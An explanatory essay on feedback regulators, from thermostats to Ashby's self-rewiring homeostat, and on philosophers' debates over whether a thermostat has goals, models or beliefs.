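# Thermostats, Ashby's homeostat and the good regulator theorem: whether simple regulation is the lowest form of mind

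## Feedback, models and three questions about mind

A regulator, or controller, is a system that acts to keep some quantity within limits despite disturbances. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and James Watt's governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. Living bodies depend on regulators too. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) gave the example of blood sugar. When it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver convert stored glycogen to glucose, and the level rises again. Engineers use the word "plant" for whatever a regulator acts on. A thermostat's plant is the room and its heater.

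Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have disagreed about whether simple regulators such as the thermostat are minds of the lowest grade. A person reaching for a glass corrects errors in the movement, much as a thermostat corrects errors in temperature. If thinking is just more error correction, the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale that has people near the top. Otherwise, thinking begins somewhere between the two, and that point has to be found.

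### How a thermostat works

The simplest thermostat can only switch a heater on or off. Someone turns the dial to 20 °C, which becomes the set point, the temperature the thermostat has to maintain. A sensor, in older models a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, responds to the temperature of the air. A switch closes to run the heater when the air is colder than the set point, and opens to stop it when the air is warmer. Because the heater warms the air and the air warms the sensor, the heater's output affects the switch that controls it, a loop called feedback.

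With this rule alone, the heater in a room at 20 °C would switch on and off with every draught. This would certainly wear out the switch, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Operation of the Control Loop*, a teaching page on heating water. Designers therefore leave a gap around the set point, called the dead band, in which the thermostat leaves the heater as it was. In the course notes *Relay Control*, the heater switches on at or below the set point minus some margin d, and off at or above the set point plus d. In home heating, d is typically 0.5 to 1 °F.

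A thermostat with a set point of 20 °C and a margin of half a degree Celsius, for example, turns the heater on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. It does not switch the heater as the room passes through 20 °C in either direction. The temperature alone therefore cannot show whether the heater is running when the room is at 20 °C, because that depends on which of the two switching temperatures the room reached last. The position of the switch records which one it was, and so serves as one bit of memory.

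The feedback here is negative, which to engineers means that the difference between the actual value and the set point drives action that reduces the difference. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that negative feedback tends to oppose what the system is already doing. He gave the house thermostat as an example and added that a badly designed one may make the temperature oscillate violently. For instance, a radiator that stays hot long after the switch opens will heat the room well past the upper edge of the band.

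Reversing a single connection in a thermostat makes the same parts unstable. The heater now comes on when the room is too hot, which makes the room hotter and keeps the heater on. Ashby remarked that nobody can then put a limit on the temperature without considering such things as the melting point of the solder. He traced six links in a gas thermostat, from the capsule that swells with heat, through a lever and a tap, to the flame and back to the capsule. Even when five of the links are fixed, the system may be stable or unstable depending on the sixth, so stability is a property of the whole loop and not of any single part.

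### From gun-laying to the study of mind

Feedback devices are old. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of the subject, opens with a passage from 1624 describing a furnace by the inventor Cornelis Drebbel that would hold its fire at any desired heat. In the 1940s people began applying the idea more widely. During the war Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in general as negative feedback.

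The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, with Wiener and Bigelow, developed that idea into a classification in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed to study any object, living or not, only through its inputs and outputs, and to call its active behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement tends toward no final condition. The three admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, so they defined a narrower class, teleological behaviour, in which the remaining error controls the action while it is under way. The present gap between the torpedo's course and its target moves its rudder, so explaining its behaviour does not require a cause that comes after its effect, which older accounts of purpose had seemed to need.

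Within this class they ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in reaching higher orders. They also compared a patient with damage to the cerebellum to a machine with badly damped feedback. When asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the patient swings the hand in wider and wider arcs until the water spills, just as the machine overshoots its target by more each time.

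Ashby had arrived at similar ideas independently. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, credits him with the first paper to join the field's central concepts, which appeared in 1940, three years before the American paper. Ashby later built the homeostat, a machine that changes its own wiring until it is stable. According to the British Library (2016), Wiener ranked the principle behind it among the great philosophical contributions of the day. Wiener named the new field cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman.

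The founders concluded, or came close to concluding, that a mind differs from a thermostat in degree, by having more variables, more loops and longer predictions. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms had appeared "so far". Ashby arranged the body's regulators in one continuous series, from those that work wholly inside the animal to the behaviour of a thirsty antelope that has to search, travel and find a safe way down to the river. He held that "the principles are uniform throughout".

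This establishes less than it seems to, because a classification that ignores whatever is inside an object will naturally put a torpedo and a cat under the same headings. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that studying the inner organisation of machines and organisms reveals deep differences. They had in mind proteins and metals, and how each kind of system stores energy. But anyone who thinks that what makes a mind is the way it produces its behaviour can also appeal to differences in inner organisation.

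### Three questions

People casually say things like "The thermostat noticed the cold and wanted the room warmer," which runs together three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the system has goals, in that its action tends toward some state and corrects departures from it. The second is whether it has a model or beliefs, meaning something inside it that represents how the world is and could be wrong. The third is whether it has phenomenal experience, meaning that there is something it is like for the system to be in the state it is in.

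In the 1943 sense the thermostat has a goal. Ashby printed a tracing in which an operator moves the control setting of a heated bath up and down and the temperature follows each time, with the set temperature serving "as if it were a goal". He qualified the claim with "as if", and he used the term broadly, allowing that even a pendulum, which swings back toward the centre from either side, shows goal-seeking behaviour. Unlike a pendulum, a thermostat has a setting that someone can change and a mechanism controlled by the distance from that setting, which is a real property but one that a simple device can have.

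The answer to the second question is different, at least if a model must be able to predict the room's temperature. The thermostat's rule contains two switching temperatures and the last position of the switch, but nothing about the size of the room, the power of the heater or the weather outside. *Relay Control* gives a basic on-off controller for a small laboratory heater in one line of code. Simulating the heater itself takes equations with seven physical constants, including two heat capacities and the temperature of the surroundings, and the controller uses none of them. So the thermostat has a goal in one clear sense but lacks a model in this predictive sense. A weather-forecasting program has the reverse combination, since it has an elaborate model of the atmosphere but does nothing to bring about any particular weather.

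Neither answer settles the third question. Ashby thought his own awareness was more certain than any other fact, but he left consciousness out of his book because he held that science can deal only with "what one man can demonstrate to another". He did give an example of people exercising learned, accurate control without being aware of it. To turn left, a cyclist must first turn the front wheel to the right, and many practised cyclists have done this hundreds of times without knowing it. But cyclists are conscious of much else, so the example cannot show that a device capable only of control has no experience. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a thermostat might have some.

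### What counts as a model

The second question is the slipperiest of the three, because "model" has several meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing the next.

The most familiar kind of model is the scale replica. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, with every length about a hundredth of the original. They gradually moved to looser examples, including a relief model of Switzerland that exaggerates the heights and a subway map that keeps only the connections between stations. They found no natural point in the series where the examples stop being models.

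Structure survives along the series, and mathematicians can describe this exactly. A homomorphism is a mapping that carries the structure of one system onto another, possibly with loss of detail. For example, each whole number can be replaced by the label "even" or "odd". Adding two numbers and then labelling the sum gives the same result as labelling the numbers first and then combining the labels (odd and odd make even). If a homomorphism loses nothing and every element has exactly one partner, it is an isomorphism. One machine is a homomorphic image of another if two procedures always give the same result: running the original machine one step and translating its new state into the terms of the image, or translating its current state first and then running the image one step.

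A mapping can hold between two systems even if neither uses it. The third sense of "model" is stricter, because the system must store an estimate, act on it, and revise it when evidence comes in. A heating controller, for example, might store an estimate of how many degrees an hour the living room gains, use it to start the boiler early enough to reach 20 °C by seven, and correct it each morning. The estimate can be wrong, which is part of why it is tempting to call it a belief.

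The fourth sense is a simulation that can run ahead of events. A controller with equations for the house could work out what would happen if the boiler started at five or at six, before starting it. A model can change over time without running ahead in this way. Conant and Ashby mention an electrical network in which the flow of electrons tracks the flow of underground water in Arizona. Because it runs in real time, it does not forecast the water's flow. A working model also doesn't have to consist of symbols. Greif (2018) contrasts Ashby's material working models of the brain with the "symbolic simulations" of the mathematician Alan Turing.

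An on-off thermostat might count as a model of the room in the loose second sense, since its switch sorts the room's many temperatures into two classes. But it isn't a replica of the room, stores no revisable estimate of it and runs no simulation. The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby summed up in their paper's title, therefore needs careful reading, because it concerns a kind of mapping. They themselves conceded that with so many definitions available, one might make practically any assertion true by adjusting them.

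### Probability and entropy

Later versions of the argument describe models in terms of probability. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A prior is the distribution someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the distribution they hold after taking it into account.

Suppose that somebody leaves a window open on 10 evenings in 100. The temperature drops fast on 8 of those 10 evenings, and on 9 of the 90 evenings when the window is shut, perhaps because of wind. Tonight it is dropping fast. The prior probability of an open window was 10 per cent. The window is open on 8 of the 17 evenings with fast drops, so the posterior probability is 8 in 17, or about 47 per cent.

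The three figures in this example (how often the window is open, and how often a fast drop follows in each case) make up a small generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce the signals that a sensor picks up. The model can be used to simulate evenings or to infer the probable cause of a signal. An ordinary thermostat does neither, and responds to 19.5 °C in the same way whatever made the room cold. A controller with this model could hold off heating when the window is probably open.

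Shannon entropy, named after the engineer Claude Shannon, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits. For example, an unheated room might be cold a quarter of the time, at the right temperature half the time and hot a quarter of the time. The base-2 logarithms of ¼ and ½ are −2 and −1, so the entropy is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If a regulator keeps the room at the right temperature all the time, the entropy is zero.

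Conant and Ashby measured the success of regulation by the entropy of the outcomes, with lower entropy meaning a better regulator. This measure works even when outcomes fall into classes with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it measures only how constant the outcomes are, so a room that is always cold has an entropy of zero, the same as one that is always comfortable.

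## The room thermostat: does it want or believe anything?

A thermostat has a goal in the 1943 sense but no model that could predict the room's temperature. Belief may not require the ability to predict, since people can believe that a room is cold without knowing how long it will take to warm up. In the 1970s and 1980s, a computer scientist and several philosophers argued over whether a thermostat believes anything, and much of the argument depends on whether a thermostat can be wrong.

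### An ice cube on the sensor

A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps the heater off in a room at 22 °C. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, the metal strip cools to well below 19.5 °C and the heater comes on. The heater runs for as long as the ice keeps the strip cold, making the room even hotter.

The ice cools the strip, and the cold strip closes the switch, so every part has worked properly. We might naturally say that the ice has fooled the thermostat, which now wrongly thinks the room is cold. But we could also say that the thermostat has made no mistake and has only failed to serve its designer's purpose, a comfortable room.

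The same doubt applies to the thermostat's goal. The error that drives the heater is the gap between the set point and the temperature of the strip. Normally the strip is about as warm as the room, so it makes no difference whether people say the thermostat is trying to keep the room or the strip at 20 °C. The ice makes the two temperatures differ, and the heater then responds to the strip's. Nothing in the thermostat's behaviour supports "it wants the room at 20 °C" over "it wants the strip at 20 °C".

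### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he set two standards for ascribing a belief to a machine. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Thermostats meet the first standard better than the second. McCarthy admitted that engineers understand them well without mentioning beliefs, and said he was defending the ascription "partly as a provocation".

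McCarthy gave his thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. Its switch is either open or closed, but a closed switch shows only that the thermostat has called for heat, and the furnace may have failed to light. The thermostat also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold". McCarthy held that the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the people describing the device.

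Without constraints, people could ascribe any belief to any object. McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that anyone could find one definition of B for every machine, so he listed criteria for judging a whole scheme of ascriptions. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, and they should change in reasonable ways, for instance through observation. The scheme should explain as much of the machine's behaviour as possible by what the machine believes will achieve its goals. If two schemes account for the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone, which does nothing, gets no beliefs.

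McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram. Codebreakers don't prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, because its behavior fits more than one scheme. If we replace "the room" with "whatever is touching the sensor" in McCarthy's three beliefs and goal, the new scheme has the same number of beliefs, is just as consistent, and explains every movement of the switch. With the ice cube in place, the thermostat has a false belief under the first scheme and a true one under the second, and the listed criteria give no reason to prefer either scheme.

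McCarthy always took the thermostat's beliefs to be about the room. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he approved of telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which describe a case similar to the ice cube. According to the instructions, a control on a window sill in a cold draught will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks around "think".

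His best defence is practical. "It thinks the room is cold" helps the owner see what has gone wrong and suggests moving the control, whereas "it correctly thinks the window sill is cold" is less helpful. This is true, but the owner, not the thermostat, cares about the room, so the choice between the two schemes depends on the owner's interests.

The benefit is a little clearer with several devices. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold. In these terms, neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but could not because a valve was stuck. Talk of false beliefs and failed attempts separates a fault in sensing from a fault in acting, though a plumber can make the same distinction by talking about sensors and valves.

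### Belief by degrees

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that anything is a believer in the full sense if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity by treating it as a rational agent. He called this strategy the intentional stance. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. From the physical stance, by contrast, people predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it.

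The intentional stance threatens to count everything as a believer. A lectern could count as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that the stance gives no predictive power here, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. The case for the thermostat is slightly better, but Dennett still called the intentional reading of it a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people of limited mechanical aptitude, and engineers can do without it.

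If that is the only difference, belief seems to depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict people particle by particle, as engineers predict thermostats. Would people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view? Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Describing the broker's beliefs and desires identifies what all these physical events have in common.

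That answer works well for stockbrokers but much less well for thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition, under which explaining behaviour by wants and beliefs is justified only if it unites cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different senses, and no single chemical or physiological mechanism covers them all, so "it wants food" unites them. A simple thermostat always turns on the heat through the same strip and the same switch, so the mechanism already unites its behaviour and attributing a belief to it adds nothing.

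Dennett first granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including some about the boiler, and then withdrew most of their content. He reasoned that the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He concluded that we should ascribe to it, at most, a belief that some A is too F or too G, and that to make A more F it should do K, without specifying what A, F, G and K are.

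Dennett then imagined adding parts to the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses and buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, fewer interpretations of the device fit. Nobody could attach this one to a train to control the speed, for example. Eventually only one interpretation works in practice, though others remain possible in principle, and at that point Dennett was willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He found "no magic moment" in this transition, but he thought the differences of degree were so large that understanding a thermostat's insides gives very little basis for understanding a person's.

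The ice cube shows what the additions achieve. Dennett held that a false belief needs a special history made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar less than a yard away from it. The plain thermostat has no such background of true beliefs to produce an error. Its state fits "the room is too cold" and "whatever is touching the sensor is too cold" equally well, so on Dennett's principles there is no fact about which of these it believes or whether it is wrong.

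Suppose the ice is put on the elaborate device's sensor while its eye detects people fanning themselves and its calendar shows July. If the device still concludes from all this that the room is cold, it has made a mistake of its own. That conclusion is hard to interpret as a truth about the sensor, because the eye and the calendar provide evidence about the room.

There are many stages in between, which supports Dennett's view that the change is gradual. A thermostat that follows the middle reading of three sensors still works with an ice cube on one of them, but fails with ice cubes on two. It tracks the room's temperature better than a single strip can, but hardly anyone would call it a thinker. However, these examples show only a gradual increase in how tightly the device's organisation fits one interpretation. Someone could accept that and still insist that belief begins at a definite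 point, for example when a device can use one source of evidence to correct another.

### Searle's refusal

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle took it as a starting fact for the study of mind that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. In his view, the thermostat is a counterexample to any theory that denies this. He also worried that such a theory could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, as psychology is supposed to do. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, then "the mind is everywhere" and the theory cannot make that distinction.

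Searle argued that people find it natural to say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, but that this is a metaphor. On this view, the ice cube causes no error in the thermostat. The only beliefs and purposes involved belong to the people who installed the thermostat and want the room comfortable.

Searle said he was asserting this without argument, which limits how much it can persuade anyone who disagrees. He also overstated McCarthy's claim. McCarthy had written that beliefs seem to characterise most machines "capable of problem solving", but Searle extended this to most of the other machines in the room, including the light switch. McCarthy replied that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs, and he had in fact excluded cars, despite their greater complexity. He compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1.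 Nobody would need a number system for those two alone, but they belong in the system once it exists. Searle's worry about finding minds everywhere applies with more force to a later theorem that attributes beliefs to every good regulator. The two men evidently discussed the thermostat in person as well, since Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's recollection of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and being told the same three things.

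Searle also listed what real beliefs would involve. They can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. This is too much to demand of every believer, since Searle himself found it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs, and it is not obvious that a dog can be superstitious. But the list also includes conditions of satisfaction, meaning whatever would have to be the case for the belief to be true, and that requirement is much harder to dismiss. The thermostat's state does not determine whether the room must be cold for it to be true or only the sensor, so the ice cube example provides part of the argument that Searle did not give.

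### Whose mistake is it?

Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, tried to explain how a physical state could be wrong without relying on anyone's interpretation of it. He started with indication. As *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) explains his view, one event indicates another if it would not have happened without the other, as smoke indicates fire. Indication can never be mistaken. The strip's bending indicates a cold room if the strip would not have bent unless the room were cold. If an ice cube bent the strip, the bending does not indicate a cold room on that occasion, so it cannot indicate one falsely.

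Dretske therefore added function, or what an indicator is there to do. People take the ringing of a faulty doorbell to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell is there to indicate that, as Feser (2010) explains in a discussion of Dretske. A designer likewise put the strip in the thermostat to indicate the temperature. So Dretske could agree with McCarthy that the iced thermostat misrepresents the room, but it is wrong only by a standard that its designer set.

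Stich describes Dretske's example of a rat that gets food for pressing a bar while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, and training connects that state to the movement of pressing. The connection forms because the state indicates that the light is on, and this gives the state the function of indicating it. Dretske counted the result as a belief, or at least a proto-belief, whose meaning helps to explain why the rat presses the bar. The meaning of the thermostat's strip also helps to explain why the heater comes on, but only because an engineer knew what the strip meant and wired it up for that reason.

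Evolution can also give things functions. Dretske gave the example of marine bacteria with internal magnets that guide them down, away from the oxygen near the surface. A bar magnet held nearby can send them up instead. The case resembles the ice cube, except that no designer gave the bacteria's magnets their job. Theories that base meaning on function are called teleological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their supporters generally take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar natural process, selected it for.

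Dretske also objected to Dennett's view. In a passage quoted on the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page *Robot Intentionality III*, he argued that a recipe for thought cannot include other people's interpretive stances, just as a recipe for candy cannot include candy. Dennett would reply that the stance is only a way of finding the pattern, which is there whether or not anyone adopts the stance.

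It is less clear that a state's function can settle what it represents, as Dretske needed. The rat's brain state indicates that the light is on, but also that a switch outside the box is closed and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich saw no way to tell which of these the state has the function of indicating. He also described birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies in a region where harmless viceroys, which look the same, are rare. When such a bird avoids a viceroy, it may be misrepresenting it as a monarch, or correctly representing it as "monarch or viceroy". In the same way, an iced thermostat might be correctly representing "cold room or cold sensor". The thermostat's function is easier to identify than the bird's, though, because its designer can say what the strip is for.

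Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, similarly argued that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, though he thought the failure pointed toward a better theory. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argued that bringing in learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation. These objections weaken Dretske's positive account of belief in rats more than his complaint about thermostats. An engineer gave the strip its job, even if nobody can yet say exactly how a rat's brain state gets its meaning.

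### What a simple detector cannot pick up

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking operates on mental representations, and he wanted a principled reason to attribute them to people but not to thermostats or paper clips. In 1986 he proposed to draw the line according to the properties a system can respond to. Some properties, such as temperature, figure in laws of nature, and philosophers call these nomic. A law connects a metal strip's temperature with its shape, so the strip can detect temperature without anything like thought. Being a crumpled shirt is a nonnomic property, because no law of nature is about crumpled shirts. Fodor argued that people need representations to recognise one, because they have to infer what it is from the light reaching their eyes and what they know about shirts.

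By this standard the thermostat has no beliefs. With the ice cube in place, it responds correctly to the temperature of its metal strip, which is the only thing it can respond to. A person who walks in and finds the heater running responds to the fact that somebody has put ice on the sensor. No law of nature covers that fact, and a metal strip does not bend because of it.

Campbell (1990), in *Semantic Properties and the Computational Model of Mind*, criticises this argument and a similar one by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. One difficulty is circularity. A person looking at a shirt also receives only light, with a certain brightness and colour at each point. To show that the person is responding to the shirt rather than to a complicated pattern of light, one seems to need to know already that the person represents shirts. Fodor's defenders can answer that crumpled shirts share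 no single pattern of light, so an explanation in terms of light would differ for each shirt and miss what the cases have in common. This resembles Dennett's answer about the Martians and the stockbroker, although Fodor wanted a sharp line and Dennett did not think there was one.

An engineer could add a camera with image-recognition software to a thermostat and train it to shut off the heater whenever there is an ice cube on the sensor, whatever the lighting or the shape of the ice. If the software is responding to the ice cube, it meets Fodor's criterion for representation, and a fairly modest addition to a thermostat is enough to meet it. If it is responding only to patterns of light, Fodor would have to explain why a person who walks in and takes the ice away is not also responding only to patterns of light.

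## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that rewires itself until it is stable

The thermostats discussed so far keep the wiring their makers gave them, so one with a reversed connection cannot correct itself. In the 1940s Ashby designed a machine that could recover from this kind of fault without anyone telling it what was wrong.

Ashby wanted to explain learning. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. He assumed that the brain is a machine, and asked what sort of machine changes its own behaviour, usually for the better.

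### Magnets, water and a stepping switch

*Biography*, by Ashby's daughter Jill, dates his first design to November 1946. He and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, built the machine at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester, from four surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control units. It took them about three months, as a sideline to research on enzymes. In his journal on 16 March 1948, Ashby noted some wiring mistakes and a burn-out, then wrote, "After all the trouble, it works."

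Each of the homeostat's four identical units has a pivoted magnet on top that can swing to either side of a central position. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The voltage in the water changes gradually from one end to the other, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on the magnet's position. A valve, or vacuum tube, turns this voltage into an output current. The current is zero when the magnet is central, grows roughly in proportion to the magnet's deviation, and reverses when the magnet swings to the other side.

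Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself. The incoming currents run through coils beside the magnet and push it one way or the other. Before reaching its coil, each current passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets how much gets through. The four units therefore have sixteen connections, each with a sign and a strength that an operator can set by hand.

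In each unit, a 25-position stepping switch called a uniselector can take over from the hand controls. Each position sets different connection values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together provide 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. A unit's switch does not move while its magnet stays within about 45° of the centre. If the magnet goes further, a relay closes and the switch steps to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

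The magnets' positions stand in for what Ashby called "essential variables", quantities such as blood sugar and body temperature that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. The 45° limit represents those limits. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, objects that if a variable is essential, it should not be able to leave its limits without killing the animal. If the animal survives, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential.

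Ashby had part of an answer, because he required the limits that trigger rewiring to lie inside the limits beyond which the animal dies. But then the trigger is more like pain than like death, and an animal can have it set wrongly. Ashby cited a seven-year-old girl who had been insensitive to pain from birth. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against the hot stove.

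### The equation, and a pair that runs away

Ashby's equation for the movement of each magnet, with his constants gathered into two, is:

d²xᵢ/dt² = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − j(dxᵢ/dt)

Here xᵢ is magnet i's angle from its central position, and t is time. Each aᵢₖ is the strength, positive or negative, of the connection from unit k to unit i, so aᵢᵢ is the strength of unit i's connection to itself. The constant h sets how hard the currents push the magnet, and depends on the valve, the voltage across the trough and the magnet's inertia. The constant j is the drag on the moving magnet relative to its inertia.

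If the drag is heavy, the magnet quickly reaches the speed at which drag balances the push. With a suitable unit of time, the equation then simplifies to dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄, so the connections alone determine whether the machine is stable.

Two units are enough to show how. Suppose that each has a connection of −1 to itself, which pulls its magnet back to the centre, and a connection of 2 to the other:

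dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂
dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − x₂

Adding the two lines shows that the sum x₁ + x₂ grows at a rate equal to itself. Subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ shrinks at a rate of three times itself. The pair therefore has growth rates of 1 and −3, and the positive rate makes it unstable. If someone nudges one magnet by 1°, the sum and the difference both start at 1°. After 4.5 units of time the sum is about 90° and the difference is almost zero, so both magnets are about 45° from the centre and still moving outwards.

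Now a uniselector steps and happens to replace one of the 2s with −2, so that the second line becomes dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − x₂. The growth rates are now −1 ± 2i. The imaginary part, 2i, makes the magnets swing from side to side, and the swings die away because the real part, −1, is negative. After another 4.5 units of time both magnets are within a degree of the centre.

Magnet 1 swings out a little further, to about 48°, before it turns back. Without the pause of two or three seconds, the switch would move on at once and throw away a setting that works. Ashby pointed out that too long a pause gives a bad setting time to do damage.

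Changing the sign of either cross-connection would have made this pair stable. With self-connections of −1, two units settle whenever the product of the two cross-connections is less than 1. Ashby calculated that if each unit is stable by itself and the strengths are otherwise random, a pair has a three in four chance of being stable.

### Two loops

The homeostat contains two feedback loops. In the fast loop, currents push the magnets and the magnets change the currents, which returns a displaced magnet to the centre if the wiring is right. In the slow loop, a magnet that has moved too far triggers the uniselector, which changes the wiring and therefore how the fast loop corrects errors. Ashby called a system that can change its own error correction in this way ultrastable.

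He explained the difference with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by working the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary autopilot responds to a small roll by increasing it, and continues "to the very end". A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed the limit, its switches would start stepping. When they reached a suitable setting, the machine would level the aeroplane and fly it normally from then on.

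The slow loop works like natural selection, making random changes and discarding the failures. Haug (2016) writes in *The Thinking Machine* that the homeostat showed how randomness can produce something that only seems purposeful, and that Ashby had decided in 1945 to follow in Darwin's footsteps. An ultrastable system also leaves its designer less to specify. An ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable. Ashby reckoned that an ultrastable one needs about six rules, which he thought few enough for an animal's genes to supply.

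In the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby went further, writing that all isolated systems of the kind he studied move toward equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely. The homeostat depends only on a weaker principle, that it keeps a stable setting if it finds one. This does not guarantee that a stable setting exists or that the machine will reach it soon.

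### What Ashby did to the machine

In the simplest test, Ashby connected one unit to itself through its uniselector and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its center position, the uniselector stepped once, and the new value happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the first three values failed and the fourth brought the magnet back.

With two units, Ashby controlled the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 himself and left the return connection to the uniselector. When he reversed his connection, the pair became unstable, and the uniselector switched to a value that reversed the return connection too. Ashby compared this with an operation by the physiologist Marina, who had cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached each in the other's place. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that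 crossed muscles are, for the brain, a change in its surroundings, much like a reversed lever on a food box.

The homeostat shows that random switching can compensate for a reversal, but this doesn't mean that the monkey's brain compensated that way. Ashby thought he could prove that animals are ultrastable. He argued that if an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, some variable inside it must have jumped from one value to another. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't establish what caused the jump. An animal that had worked out what was wrong would show the same pattern. Ashby also admitted that direct evidence of such variables in the nervous system was "almost entirely lacking".

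In another test, which Ashby thought of only after finishing the machine, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. Three connected units that had been stable became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a stable setting with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again. The new setting depended on the fibre, although Ashby had not designed the machine to detect one.

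Ashby also trained the homeostat by punishment. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit, which set the switches stepping. This happened in the first two tests. In the next three, magnet 2 moved the opposite way.

No part of the machine represents the rule Ashby was enforcing. He and the homeostat together formed a larger system, in which any wiring that produced the forbidden movement triggered its own replacement. This gives punishment a purely mechanical meaning, at least in a simple case. Ashby set aside training by reward because he thought that in mammals it relied on specialised mechanisms that nobody yet understood.

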